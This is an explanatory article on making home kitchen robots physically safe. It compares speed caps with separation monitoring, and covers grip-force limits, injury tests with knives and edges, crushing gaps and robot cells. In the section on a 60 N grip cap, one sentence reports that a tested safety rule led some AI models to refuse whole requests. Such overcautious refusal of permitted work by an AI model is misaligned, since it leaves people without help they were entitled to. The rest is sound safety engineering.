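A designer can cap the robot's speed so that any contact stays within the contact limit, or let the robot move fast and stop it before a person reaches it.

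### Slow enough to touch

Rearranging the model's formula gives the highest speed at which a collision stays within a force limit F:

v = F/√(μk)

μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part, and k is the body part's stiffness. For the chest, F is 280 N and k is 25,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 3.6 kg for the lighter kitchen robot, which caps its speed at about 0.93 m/s, and 13.3 kg for the heavier one, which caps its speed at about 0.49 m/s.

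The model's constants are consistent with a separate energy limit. In the model, the chest has absorbed 1.57 joules when the contact force reaches 280 N. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists a limit of 1.6 joules for blunt contact with the chest.

| Body part | Force limit | Lighter robot's cap | Heavier robot's cap |
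|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.42 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 1.15 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 0.93 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.26 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.16 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

How much the speed caps slow a robot depends on which row the designer has to plan for. At its chest cap, the lighter robot moves its gripper through its full 0.8 m reach in 0.9 seconds, but the same movement takes about 5 seconds if a toddler's face might be in the way. The lower chest limit of 110 N that Behrens and colleagues proposed would reduce the chest caps to 0.36 and 0.19 m/s.

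Because v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, these caps assume the person is standing still. If the cook walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the model gives about 480 N for the lighter robot, so no limit on the robot's speed could keep that collision within 280 N.

### The 250 mm/s convention

Factories have long followed a simpler convention of keeping an industrial robot's tool at or below 250 mm/s while a technician stands next to the robot and drives it with a handheld control, for example to teach it a new path. At that speed the tool moves 12.5 cm in half a second, so the technician has some time to step back or stop it.

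The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also uses 250 mm/s to define a new class of small robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that a Class I robot must have an arm of no more than 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. If a robot meets all three limits, its safety functions can meet a lower standard of reliability.

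Mass matters because 250 mm/s isn't a safe contact speed for every robot. Thumm and colleagues criticise the final draft of the standard for treating it as safe, since a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed and even a light robot can injure someone with a sharp edge. At 250 mm/s, the lighter kitchen robot hits a trapped hand with 137 N, just within the limit for sustained contact, while the heavier one reaches 306 N. Both exceed the limit for the face.

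### Stopping before a person arrives

The second method, called speed and separation monitoring, needs a sensor that tracks how close people are. The separation distance is the gap at which the robot must begin to stop so that it is still before a person reaches it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, set out the specification's formula, which adds up six distances:

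S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the kitchen robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

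| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.3) s | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.15 m |
| Sensor reach and position errors | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The robot therefore has to start braking when someone is about 1.1 m from its nearest moving part. If it stands in the middle of a 2.4 by 3 m kitchen and stretches its arm 0.8 m towards a person, that person has to be at least 1.9 m from its shoulder, and even the corners of the room are only 1.92 m away. In practice, the robot could work at this speed only when its arm was folded or nobody was in the kitchen.

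The person's approach accounts for the largest part of the separation distance, and it depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. When a system can't measure a person's speed, Bricher and Müller assume 1.6 m/s at distances above 0.5 m and 2 m/s below that, since hands can move faster than a walking body. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, which shortens the required distance by 18 cm. But a child can run into even a small kitchen. If the child runs at 3 m/s, the kitchen robot would need a separation distance of 1.65 m.

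Slow sensing increases the distance further. Bricher and Müller tested four neural networks that find people in camera images, and the networks' worst delays ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 seconds. The kitchen robot would need 2.9 m with a reaction time of 0.81 seconds, and more than 11 m with the 4.1 seconds that the guardrail CORE took per image. Of the four networks, the one with the longest delay was also the most accurate at locating body parts, so a designer who chooses a faster one gives up some accuracy.

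A robot can slow down as someone approaches, rather than stopping as soon as they cross the line, because a slower arm needs less time and distance to stop. With the same braking strength, the kitchen robot could move at 0.65 m/s when the gap is 0.8 m and at about 0.23 m/s when it is 0.5 m. It would have to be stationary at a gap of 0.36 m.

In process engineers' terms, a speed cap moderates the hazard because it limits the arm's energy in every collision, including ones nobody foresaw. Separation monitoring is an active control that depends on sensing. If the camera misses someone behind an open fridge door, the arm can hit them at full speed. A speed cap set in software is weaker protection than one built into the gearing, though.

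### What the limits cost in time

Thumm and colleagues compared both methods on the same human movements. They recorded six people who stacked blocks, solved puzzles, drove screws and assembled parts next to a stationary robot arm. They then simulated how much of its normal work the arm could have done under different rules.

| Rule | Share of full-speed work completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
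| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Full speed, but 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| Limit impact energy, assuming any contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| Limit impact energy, checking whether contact could trap someone | 92.6% |

The constant cap allowed more than five times as much work as the fixed stopping zone. But these people were within the robot's reach most of the time, whereas a home kitchen is often empty. A robot with a fixed zone can work at full speed when nobody is there, while the cap always applies. If the percentages held in a kitchen, the stopping zone would allow more work than the cap once the room was empty more than about a third of the time.

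In Bricher and Müller's experiment, a real robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. At a constant 50 mm/s, the strictest of their limits, the job took 35.1 seconds. A laser scanner that slowed the arm only when someone was near cut the time to 27.0 seconds, and cameras that located individual body parts cut it to 22.8. The experiment covered only one person and one task, and the camera system isn't certified for safety use.

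*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference. In a simulation of just over four hours, an arm with a standard separation module completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place route. A controller that used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm completed 789, because it could slow down or move slightly aside where the standard module stopped. The lap counts probably exaggerate the benefit, since the arm's average speed rose only about fivefold, from 15% to 81% of the planned speed. The faster controller also missed 7% of the points on its route, while the standard module missed none.

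Even with prediction, Parma and colleagues found moments in tests with a real arm when the gap was below the minimum and the arm was still moving towards the person. The person had sped up faster than the controller predicted, and the arm couldn't reverse immediately. They suggest a larger safety margin, which would lose some of the speed gained from prediction.

Gains in working factories have been smaller. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used cameras to record where people walked around two factory robots over several shifts. They replayed these movements against different stopping zones and counted how often each would have stopped the robot. In one cell, the best choice reduced the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

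The most productive zone size depends on how many people walk past, which differed between the two factories. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but more passers-by walk into it and stop the robot. A small zone causes fewer interruptions but requires a slower arm or harder braking, so the smallest zone isn't always the most productive. A robot that moves from room to room would have to work out the best size again in each one.

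### Faster near a hand, slower near a face

A robot that can detect which body part it might hit doesn't always have to use the strictest speed limit. For one Franka Emika arm with no gripper or load, Zanella and colleagues calculated average limits of 1.55 m/s for the chest and 0.22 m/s for the face. If the robot can't detect where people are, the limit for the face has to apply everywhere. Using the specification's simpler estimate of the arm's mass, that limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person could also be trapped. Good sensing can therefore let the arm move more than ten times faster near a chest or a free hand.

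SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues' method, calculates many times a second everywhere the person and the arm could be by the time the arm has stopped. If those regions overlap, it checks whether the arm could trap a body part against a table, against itself or against another body part. It then compares the arm's energy with a limit for that body part and type of contact. If the planned movement fails the check, the arm follows a braking path that has already passed it.

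This method completed 92.6% of the full-speed work in the simulation and 93.7% on a real arm. Thumm and colleagues also pressed the arm against a measuring device that imitates trapped body parts, and no reading exceeded their limits. But they tracked people with a laboratory motion-capture system. A home robot would have to rely on its own cameras, and Bricher and Müller found that networks struggled with partly hidden bodies and outstretched arms, both common in kitchens.

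The choice of limit matters as much as the sensing, especially for the face. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that slowed to 70% of its normal speed, based on a calculation that left out contact with people's heads. Including the face would have required slowing to about 43%, which matches the energy limit of 0.11 joules that Thumm and colleagues use for the face. In the collision model, however, a face that absorbs 0.11 joules experiences about 130 N, twice the force limit of 65 N. Staying within 65 N would require slowing to about 22% of normal speed.

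### Trapped fingers, sharp edges and hot water

A speed cap limits the initial blow but not how hard the arm keeps pushing afterwards. The motors must be strong enough to hold the arm and its load straight out, so they are also strong enough to press down hard. If each arm's mass is spread evenly along its length, the heavier robot's shoulder motor can press a trapped hand against a worktop with about 340 N at full reach, however slowly the arm moves. The limit for sustained contact is 140 N. The lighter robot can press with only about 70 N in this position, although it can push harder closer to its shoulder. Preventing slow crushing therefore requires weaker motors or a force limit as well as a speed cap.

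Speed limits must be far lower for sharp edges than for blunt surfaces. For a trapped hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.49 joules from a blunt surface but only 0.02 joules from an edge. If all of the arm's energy goes into the hand, an edge lowers the lighter robot's speed limit from about 0.5 to 0.1 m/s, and the heavier robot's from 0.22 to 0.04 m/s.

Experiments on pig dew claws and chicken drumsticks in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) suggest that edged and pointed objects can strike without causing open wounds below 0.5 m/s, and in some cases up to 1 m/s. The experiments couldn't reliably show bruising. The results also depend on the mass behind the object. Under the 0.02 joule limit, only about 0.16 kg could strike a trapped hand at 0.5 m/s, which is far less than the mass of either robot's arm.

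Speed limits give even less protection against heat. Water at 95 °C scalds someone however slowly it reaches them, and a robot carrying a pan of it at a quarter of the speed takes four times as long to cross the room.

An abrupt stop can also cause the spill. When the kitchen robot brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, the water in a pan 24 cm wide rises about 4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can carry it higher. If the robot takes one second to stop, the water rises only about 1.2 cm. But the robot then travels 0.5 m while braking, and the separation distance grows from 1.1 to about 2.6 m, which is more than the width of the kitchen. If the water is hot, the robot has to move slowly from the start or leave the pan on the stove.

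### When the robot stops too often

Frequent stops slow a robot's work and make it harder to plan. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety stops and slowdowns as a major source of uncertainty in how long a job takes. In a survey of German companies that install robots, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do.

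Users may respond by switching the limit off, though none of these studies measured how often that happens. In factories, by contrast, Bajrami and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to change a safety setup that had already passed its tests, even for a 9% gain, because any change required a new risk assessment.

A family has no such procedure. If a robot freezes whenever someone walks to the fridge, its owner has an obvious reason to look for a setting to turn this off. Slowing to 0.2 m/s when someone is half a metre away would be less annoying than stopping 1.1 m away, and would still limit the force of a bump to the chest from the lighter robot to about 60 N.

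## Grip force, tools and held objects

A gripper that can hold a jar lid tightly can squeeze a finger just as tightly, however slowly the arm moves, so designers need to know how much force household tasks require. If a task needs less force than a person's hand can safely take, a designer can cap the grip force without preventing the robot from doing the task. The specification's limit for sustained force on the hand is 140 N.

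### How much force do chores take?

Opening a drawer takes roughly a tenth of that. *VidForce* (2026) reports peak handle forces of 9.6 to 14.4 N for six drawers of a living-room sideboard. Doors often need a little more. US accessibility rules allow up to 22 N for interior hinged doors, except fire doors.

A force cap can also be too low. In *PhysVLMM* (2026), a simulated robot pulled every door and drawer in 120 kitchens with a fixed force between 3 and 12 N. Half opened no more than 24% of the way. The robot pulled for only one second, so a longer pull would have opened some further, but the simulation used resistances based on measurements in real homes.

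The right force is also hard to choose by looking. A model in *VidForce* that estimates force from video predicted 16.4 to 19.1 N for the six sideboard drawers, which was too high for every drawer. It couldn't tell the stiff drawers from the loose ones because they look the same. A robot that set its own force cap from a camera image would need a generous margin.

A simpler approach is to pull gently and stop when nothing moves. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a door-opening robot that Jain and Kemp built in the late 2000s. It succeeded in 21 of 24 trials with unlocked doors and detected the lock in all six trials with locked doors. It stopped safely after every failure.

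Jars need much more force. When two fingers grip a lid from opposite sides, the turning force they can apply is

T = μFd

where F is the squeeze from each finger, d is the width of the lid and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip each other. Suppose a stiff lid 7 cm wide takes 3 N·m to loosen and μ is 0.5. Each finger then has to squeeze with about 86 N. Rubber pads that raise μ to 0.8 reduce this to 54 N.

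Cutting a ripe tomato with a sharp knife takes a few newtons of force, while cutting a raw carrot or a pumpkin can take tens of newtons.

Helping someone stand takes the most force. If a 70 kg person puts a fifth of their weight on the robot, the arm has to support about 140 N. At full reach, the motors can lift only 10 N on the lighter kitchen robot and about 50 N on the heavier one. A robot could instead lock its joints with brakes and let the person pull themselves up on the arm, as they would on a grab rail, if the brakes are strong enough and the base doesn't tip.

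### Holding 1 kg without dropping it

A gripper that squeezes an object from two sides holds it up by friction. Each finger can support a weight of μF, so the object stays put as long as

2μF ≥ m(g + a)

where m is its mass, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and a is any upward acceleration of the arm. The table gives the squeeze needed for a 1 kg object. The acceleration in the third column is the same as when the kitchen robot brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, and the last column doubles the force as a safety margin. The friction values are illustrative.

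| Surface | Held still | Accelerating upwards at 3.3 m/s² | With a twofold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, with rubber pads (μ = 0.8) | 6 N | 8 N | 16 N |
| Dry (μ = 0.5) | 10 N | 13 N | 26 N |
| Wet (μ = 0.2) | 25 N | 33 N | 66 N |
| Greasy (μ = 0.1) | 49 N | 66 N | 131 N |

Gripping a greasy surface takes eight times as much force as gripping dry rubber, which is almost the limit for a human hand. The humanoid Sprout, whose software caps fingertip force at 12 N, could hold about 1.2 kg at a friction coefficient of 0.5, but only about 0.5 kg if the object were wet.

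A low cap on grip force makes crushed fingers less likely, but it can also make the robot drop an object some time after picking it up. For example, a robot with a 20 N cap might lift a damp 1 kg glass jug with a coefficient of friction of 0.3. The grasp seems secure at first because it takes only 16 N to hold the jug while the arm is stationary. When the arm speeds up, the required force rises to 22 N and the jug slips out. If it falls 0.9 m, it lands with almost 9 joules, more than four times the energy of the lighter robot's arm at 1 m/s, and it may shatter or hit a toddler.

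The robot usually doesn't know the friction in advance, because it can't judge it reliably from a camera image. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can learn more by acting, for instance by giving an object a small push to see how it responds. A robot could raise the jug a centimetre above the worktop, check for slipping with touch sensors in its fingertips, and put the jug down again if it slips. This check takes a second or two per object and fails if the jug gets wetter while the robot is carrying it.

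Finger shape can reduce the required grip force much more than a careful choice of grip can. Suppose the robot holds a 600 g dinner plate, 26 cm across, flat by its rim. The plate's weight tends to tip it out of the gripper, and the fingers resist with a lever only as long as their overlap with the plate. A 1 cm overlap requires a grip force of about 71 N, while a 3 cm overlap requires about 20 N. By the same calculation, a 1 kg pan requires about 25 N if the fingers cover 8 cm of the handle and the pan's centre is 20 cm beyond them.

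### Six kitchen tasks with a 60 N cap

A 60 N cap would be less than half the hand's limit for sustained contact. These estimates show how the cap would affect the tasks on the owner's list.

| Task | Force needed | With a 60 N cap | What can still injure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a dishwasher | 20–40 N to hold a wet plate, 10–15 N to push the rack | Possible | A greasy plate slips and breaks |
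| Carrying a 1 kg pan of hot water | About 25 N on the handle | Possible | The water |
| Chopping vegetables | From a few newtons to tens | Mostly possible | The blade |
| Opening a jar | 50–90 N on the lid | Possible for some jars | The glass |
| Fetching medicine | A few newtons | Possible | The wrong drug |
| Helping a person stand | Up to about 140 N through the arm | Only if the arm locks | A fall |

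The cap takes away very little of the robot's usefulness here. It rules out stiff jars and active lifting, but the owner could solve the problem for many of the jars with a cheap lever that breaks the vacuum under the lid. A mechanical cap has no effect on tasks that need less force than it allows, whereas the safety rule that Xie and colleagues tested led some models to refuse whole requests.

Loading the dishwasher and fetching medicine rarely require enough force to crush a hand, so a designer can remove most of the crushing hazard and the robot can still do both tasks. Chopping is different because the force it requires, or even less, can injure someone.

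Even 60 N isn't necessarily gentle for a child or for someone with arthritis.

### Less hazardous fingers

The most dependable way to cap grip force is to fit a motor and gears that can't exceed the cap. A slip clutch, which gives way above a set force, also works without software. Many grippers instead use software to limit the motor's current, and someone can change that limit. Robotiq's 2F-85, a common laboratory gripper, can be set to grip with about 20 to 235 N, so its upper settings exceed the limit for the hand.

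A cap on steady force doesn't limit the initial pinch. The fingers and the motor's rotor are already moving when they reach a trapped thumb, and their energy adds to the squeeze. Closing slowly for the last few centimetres solves most of this problem and adds only a fraction of a second to each grasp.

Rounded edges matter because injuries depend on pressure as well as force. A finger pad that presses on 1 cm² of skin with 60 N exerts a pressure of 0.6 N/mm², but if the same force acts through the pad's corner on a strip 1 mm wide and 10 mm long, the pressure is 6 N/mm². ISO/TS 15066 allows roughly 2 to 3 N/mm² on the hand and fingers, so only the flat contact is acceptable.

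Designers of fixed machines often protect fingers by making gaps either too narrow for an adult's fingertip (up to 4 mm) or wide enough to leave room for a finger (never below 25 mm). Neither rule suits a general-purpose gripper, which has to open wide enough for a mug and close far enough to hold a plate. The gripper could still open only slightly wider than each object. With 4 mm of clearance on each side of a 7 cm mug, an adult's finger would not fit between the jaw and the mug, but a whole hand could get between the jaws before they reached the mug.

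Soft fingers, such as air-filled silicone ones, bend around an object and spread the force over more of its surface. An underactuated hand gets a similar result with rigid parts. It has more joints than motors, so when one segment meets the object and stops, the others keep closing until they touch it too. Fingers that wrap underneath a cup support it from below and need little friction. These designs are less precise and worse at holding a tool steady, and a blade or broken glass can puncture soft fingers.

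Robots can do some tasks without squeezing. Jain and Kemp's later robot had a compliant arm with a hook instead of a gripper, and they tested it on seven cabinet doors and three drawers. A hook has no jaws to crush a finger, but it can still trap one against the handle.

A gripper that opens when the power fails releases a trapped hand but also drops whatever it is carrying, such as a pan. A gripper held closed by a spring or a self-locking screw keeps hold of either one. Holding on is usually the better choice for a robot that carries hot or breakable things, but the gripper then needs a release that someone can work with one hand and no electricity. Using the spring's strength to set the maximum grip force also prevents a software fault from tightening the grip further.

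### Knives in silicone and pig tissue

Force caps help least with blades. If a kitchen knife with an edge 0.01 mm wide touches the skin along 1 cm, pressing with 5 N, the weight of half a litre of water, produces 50 N/mm². Staying within the pressure limit of 2 N/mm² would mean pressing with only 0.2 N, which is too little to cut anything. The pressure limits come from tests with blunt probes, so this comparison is only illustrative, but no plausible correction would produce a cap that protects fingers and still lets the robot cut an onion.

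A knife cuts with less force when it slides across a surface while pressing than when it is pushed straight down, so a robot arm holding one can cut someone if it slips sideways, even when it is barely pressing.

*Sharp and Acute Contact* (2014) argues that useful robots have to handle potentially dangerous tools, for example to slice bread. The German Aerospace Center, which had already crash-tested its lightweight arm, therefore gave the arm sharp tools. In *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues tested whether detecting a collision could limit injuries to biological tissue. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011), also by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, describes a fuller set of experiments.

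The researchers used a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They removed the original handles and glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that nothing would give way and soften the stab. The 14 kg arm then stabbed a silicone block and a dead pig's leg with the tools, and also cut the leg. A wrist sensor recorded the force.

In the first tests, the arm pushed the kitchen knife towards a point 8 cm inside the silicone at 0.25 m/s, the conventional factory speed limit. Without collision detection, the knife went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N. The arm stopped there only because its built-in self-protection mechanism was triggered. A wound that deep could reach the heart through the chest, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*. A speed limit that makes a bump tolerable can therefore still allow a fatal stab.

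With collision detection, the knife went in less than 6 mm. When the readings from the arm's joint sensors don't match the planned movement, the software registers a collision and stops the arm or lets it go slack. In some of the other tests, collision detection prevented any visible injury.

Finally, Haddadin let the robot stab at his own arm with detection switched on. Only the fastest stab, at 0.75 m/s, scratched the skin.

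Collision detection can prevent a deep stab, though it could do almost nothing to soften a blow to the head in the crash tests, because a stab takes longer. A hard impact with the head lasts only 4 to 10 milliseconds, so it is over before the motors can reverse. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s takes at least 140 milliseconds to go 35 mm into soft material, which gives the software time to respond.

The volunteer test is weaker evidence than the silicone and pig tests. It involved one healthy adult, who had designed the system and whose arm was free to move away. Protecting a toddler whose face is against a cupboard and can't move away would be much harder.

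Collision detection also works best when the knife isn't supposed to touch anything. Live Science notes that collision detection can't tell a tomato from a baseball that has rolled onto the cutting board. If chopping an onion takes 20 N, the software has to tolerate at least 20 N at the board, and a finger there would be subjected to that force before the arm stopped. A designer could make the arm very sensitive while it carries the knife and reduce the sensitivity only during the cut. That would protect people who walk past but not someone who reaches across the board during a cut.

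Better touch sensing might narrow this gap. Pagliarani and colleagues cite work in which software learned to distinguish intended contact from unintended collisions. Some table saws detect skin by its electrical conductivity and stop the blade within a few milliseconds. But meat and wet vegetables also conduct electricity, so this method would probably give constant false alarms in a kitchen.

### Screwdrivers, corners and thin edges

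Many held objects, such as a screwdriver, a baking tray or the corner of a metal box, are neither blunt nor as sharp as a knife. The limits in ISO 10218-2:2025 don't cover them.

Force is also a poor guide to whether an edge or corner will cut skin. In drop tests reported in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, a right-angled metal corner cut the skin of chicken drumsticks at an average of 78 N and that of pig claws at an average of 496 N, though the pig results varied widely. The skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, which is thicker than chicken skin and within the range for pigs. A corner that stays within the hand's 140 N limit might therefore cut someone or leave only a dent.

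The researchers instead tried to control mass and speed. They chose an arm posture that reduced the effective mass at the tip of a screwdriver to 1.5 kg, then drove the screwdriver into pig claws against a wall at 0.1 m/s. The 16 successful contacts left eight imprints and no open wounds. The edge of a circuit board at 0.2 m/s left an imprint all 13 times but did not break the skin. At 0.1 m/s, though, the kitchen robot would take eight seconds to move a tool through its full reach.

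A hand that is free to recoil can tolerate more than one that is not. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) swung weighted pendulums at pig feet in 1,080 tests. The metal struck at an angle and slid along the skin, and they recorded the lowest energy that caused a cut or graze.

| Shape | No cuts or grazes below | Speed limit, lighter robot | Speed limit, heavier robot |
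|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angled corner | 0.78 J | 0.62 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Sheet 1.6 mm thick | 1.10 J | 0.74 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Right-angled wedge | 2.68 J | 1.16 m/s | 0.52 m/s |

The speed limits are calculated from these energies and the effective masses of the two kitchen robots, 4 and 20 kg. These limits are probably too high. The corner's threshold is barely above the lowest energy tested, about 0.7 joules, so weaker blows might also cut. Kirschner and colleagues also found that skin withstood more than twice as much energy in sliding contacts as in head-on ones, and they expect human skin to be no tougher than a pig's. They did not test a sharpened blade.

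The permitted speed for the corner is more than twice as high with the lighter arm as with the heavier one. Filing the corner down until it behaves like a wedge would nearly double the permitted speed for either robot.

### Safer tools and containers

A designer who can't make a knife safe in a gripper can sometimes replace it with a tool that does the same chopping with enclosed blades, which a hand can't easily reach while they are moving. In a push-down chopper, the blades sit inside a container and the robot presses on the lid. Most food processors won't run until the lid is locked.

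With an enclosed chopper, the robot can dice an onion but can't carve a chicken or slice a loaf, which require an open blade. Someone also has to remove and wash the blades, and if the robot does this, it handles a bare blade again. A dishwasher-safe cutting insert that slides into a guard would reduce this exposure. Pressing the lid on hard vegetables may take more than 60 N, so the chopper might need its own motor or a long lever.

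Knives with blunt tips are a smaller change. Whether a knife breaks through skin and clothing depends mostly on its tip. Once it is through, the sharpness of the edge matters more. In 2005, three British emergency doctors, Emma Hern, Will Glazebrook and Mike Beckett, argued in the *BMJ* that shops should stop selling long pointed kitchen knives. None of the ten chefs they asked thought the long point was essential. Sharp instruments are used in around two in five homicides in England and Wales, and kitchen knives are among the most common.

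This evidence supports blunt tips as a protection against stabbing, but it doesn't show how many injuries they prevent. The doctors based their argument on how stab wounds happen and how cooks work, not on a trial. People determined to hurt someone may also find another weapon. A robot that has only blunt-tipped knives can't do the same unless it can also reach the family's ordinary ones. A rounded tip makes little difference to the robot's cooking, since chopping uses the edge. It would greatly limit the kind of wound that worried the German researchers, but the knife could still cut fingers, which is the more likely kitchen accident.

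For hot liquids, the equivalent is a vessel that spills slowly. If an open pan tips over, a litre of water can pour out almost at once. With a locking lid that has 1 cm² of holes, and 5 cm of water above the holes, roughly 0.06 litres would escape each second, so someone would have a few seconds to get out of the way or set the pan upright. The lid needs holes because a sealed pan of boiling water would build up pressure, but the steam that escapes can burn. The robot also has to take the lid off to add pasta.

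Handles and tool mounts can also be designed for safety. A robot with a keyed coupling at its wrist instead of fingers can use only tools that fit the coupling. Its dock could hold a brush, a ladle and a jar opener but no blades, or it could hold a cutter whose spring-loaded guard opens only when pressed against the cutting board. Relief valves that fit only one way round use the same principle.

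But a set of special tools makes the robot much less general. It can't pick up a sock or a medicine bottle without some kind of gripper, and a gripper that can hold a wooden spoon can also hold a carving knife, because their handles are nearly the same. The dock limits the robot only if ordinary knives are out of reach. An attacker could also fairly easily tape a blade to the ladle.

### Guidance on end-effectors

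An end-effector is whatever is attached to the end of a robot's arm, such as a gripper, a suction cup or a welding torch. ISO/TR 20218-1, published in 2018, gives guidance on designing end-effectors for industrial robots and fitting them safely. As a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements. It supplements the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, and the 2025 edition now includes much of the same material.

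The 2011 standard already prohibited grippers from releasing a load in a way that endangers anyone if they lose electricity, air pressure or vacuum. It also required detachable tools to stay firmly attached during use. If releasing a tool could be dangerous, the robot was allowed to release it only in a designated place or under controlled conditions, which in a kitchen would mean at the dock.

For robots that share a space with people, the standards advise against any contact with edges and corners. In a factory, an engineer can follow this advice by choosing the gripper and the part together, rounding or covering whatever sticks out, and then assessing the combination. A home robot may hold a sponge and then a cheese grater, so its manufacturer could at best test broad classes of objects by weight, sharpness and temperature, and would then depend on the robot's cameras to classify each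 object correctly.

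## Workspace layout, reach and falls

A blade or gripper can injure only people within its reach. A designer can therefore remove some hazards without changing the arm or the tool, by limiting where the robot can go, how far it can extend and how narrow it can make the gaps around it.

### Rails, stops and separate routes

A robot bolted to the floor can't run over anyone's feet, roll down the stairs or fall on a child. Mounting it on a rail along the worktop keeps most of these advantages and lets it reach more of the kitchen. On a rail, the kitchen robot could do four of the six tasks on its owner's list: loading the dishwasher, carrying the pan, chopping vegetables and opening jars. It could fetch medicine only from a kitchen cupboard, and it couldn't help anyone out of an armchair in the living room.

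Mechanical stops are solid blocks that a joint runs into at the end of its allowed range. They are effective because the floor area an arm can sweep grows with the square of its reach. An arm that reaches 0.8 m and turns in a full circle covers 2.0 m², or 28% of a 2.4 by 3 m kitchen. A stop that keeps the arm on the worktop side halves this area. Cutting the reach to 0.6 m reduces the full circle's area by 44%, but if the shoulder is 25 cm from the worktop, the robot can use only the front 35 cm of the surface. As with speed caps, a physical stop is harder to remove than a software limit.

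Separate routes keep people and robots from meeting. A warehouse can reserve whole aisles for robots, but most homes have one hallway that everyone uses. A raised threshold can still keep a small-wheeled robot out of a nursery without sensors or software. A stair gate can keep a toddler out of the kitchen while a robot works there, but someone has to close it.

### How wide a gap has to be

Where a person and a moving part share a space, the designer can leave a gap too wide for the part to crush the person. *Minimum gaps to avoid crushing of parts of the human body* (ISO 13854:2017) sets a minimum gap for each body part.

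| Body part | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Whole body | 500 mm |
| Head | 300 mm |
| Leg | 180 mm |
| Foot or arm | 120 mm |
| Hand, wrist or fist | 100 mm |
| Toes | 50 mm |
| Finger | 25 mm |

Suppose the kitchen has a worktop 60 cm deep along one side and tall cupboards along the other, with a 1.2 m aisle between them. The robot runs on a rail against the worktop. Its base is 50 cm deep, and its shoulder is above the middle of the base.

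| Gap | Width | Wide enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Between the base and the cupboards behind it | 70 cm | A whole body |
| Between the gripper and the cupboards, with the arm stretched backwards | 15 cm | An arm, but not a leg or head |
| Between the gripper and the tiles behind the worktop | 5 cm | A finger, but not a hand |
| Between the gripper and the worktop | None | Nothing |

A stop that prevents the arm from turning backwards removes the hazard at the second gap. Shortening the reach by 5 cm widens the third gap to 10 cm, which is enough for a hand, and puts only the very back of the worktop out of reach. The fourth gap has no such solution, because the gripper has to touch the worktop to put down a plate. The same is true inside the dishwasher. In these places, protection has to come from limits on force and speed.

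The calculation also depends on the rail, because a robot that drives freely can back up to the cupboards and close the 70 cm gap while someone is in it.

The standard covers only crushing, not other hazards such as impact and shearing (ISO, 2017). The arm can still hit a hand in a wide gap, but the hand is free to recoil, which cuts the lighter kitchen robot's peak force by almost two thirds in the collision model.

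### Robot cells and family kitchens

Factories and warehouses usually go further and put the robot in a cell, an area with barriers that keep people out while it moves. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged humanoid that moves plastic bins. The company's *Built for the Real World*, published shortly before it launched the fifth version of Digit, describes keeping every Digit at a customer's site in a cell like this.

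Cells take up a lot of room. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, one cell occupies 18.6 m², about two and a half times the area of the example kitchen, and 150 occupy roughly 2,800 m². Diez was promoting a new robot designed to work without barriers, but the calculation supports his point about space.

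A cell is reliable because one company controls the building and chooses and trains the people who enter. An engineer can measure the gaps once and expect them to stay the same. In a home, the owner may move a table, or a visitor may park a pushchair behind the robot and turn a 70 cm gap into a 20 cm one, and no engineer rechecks the room.

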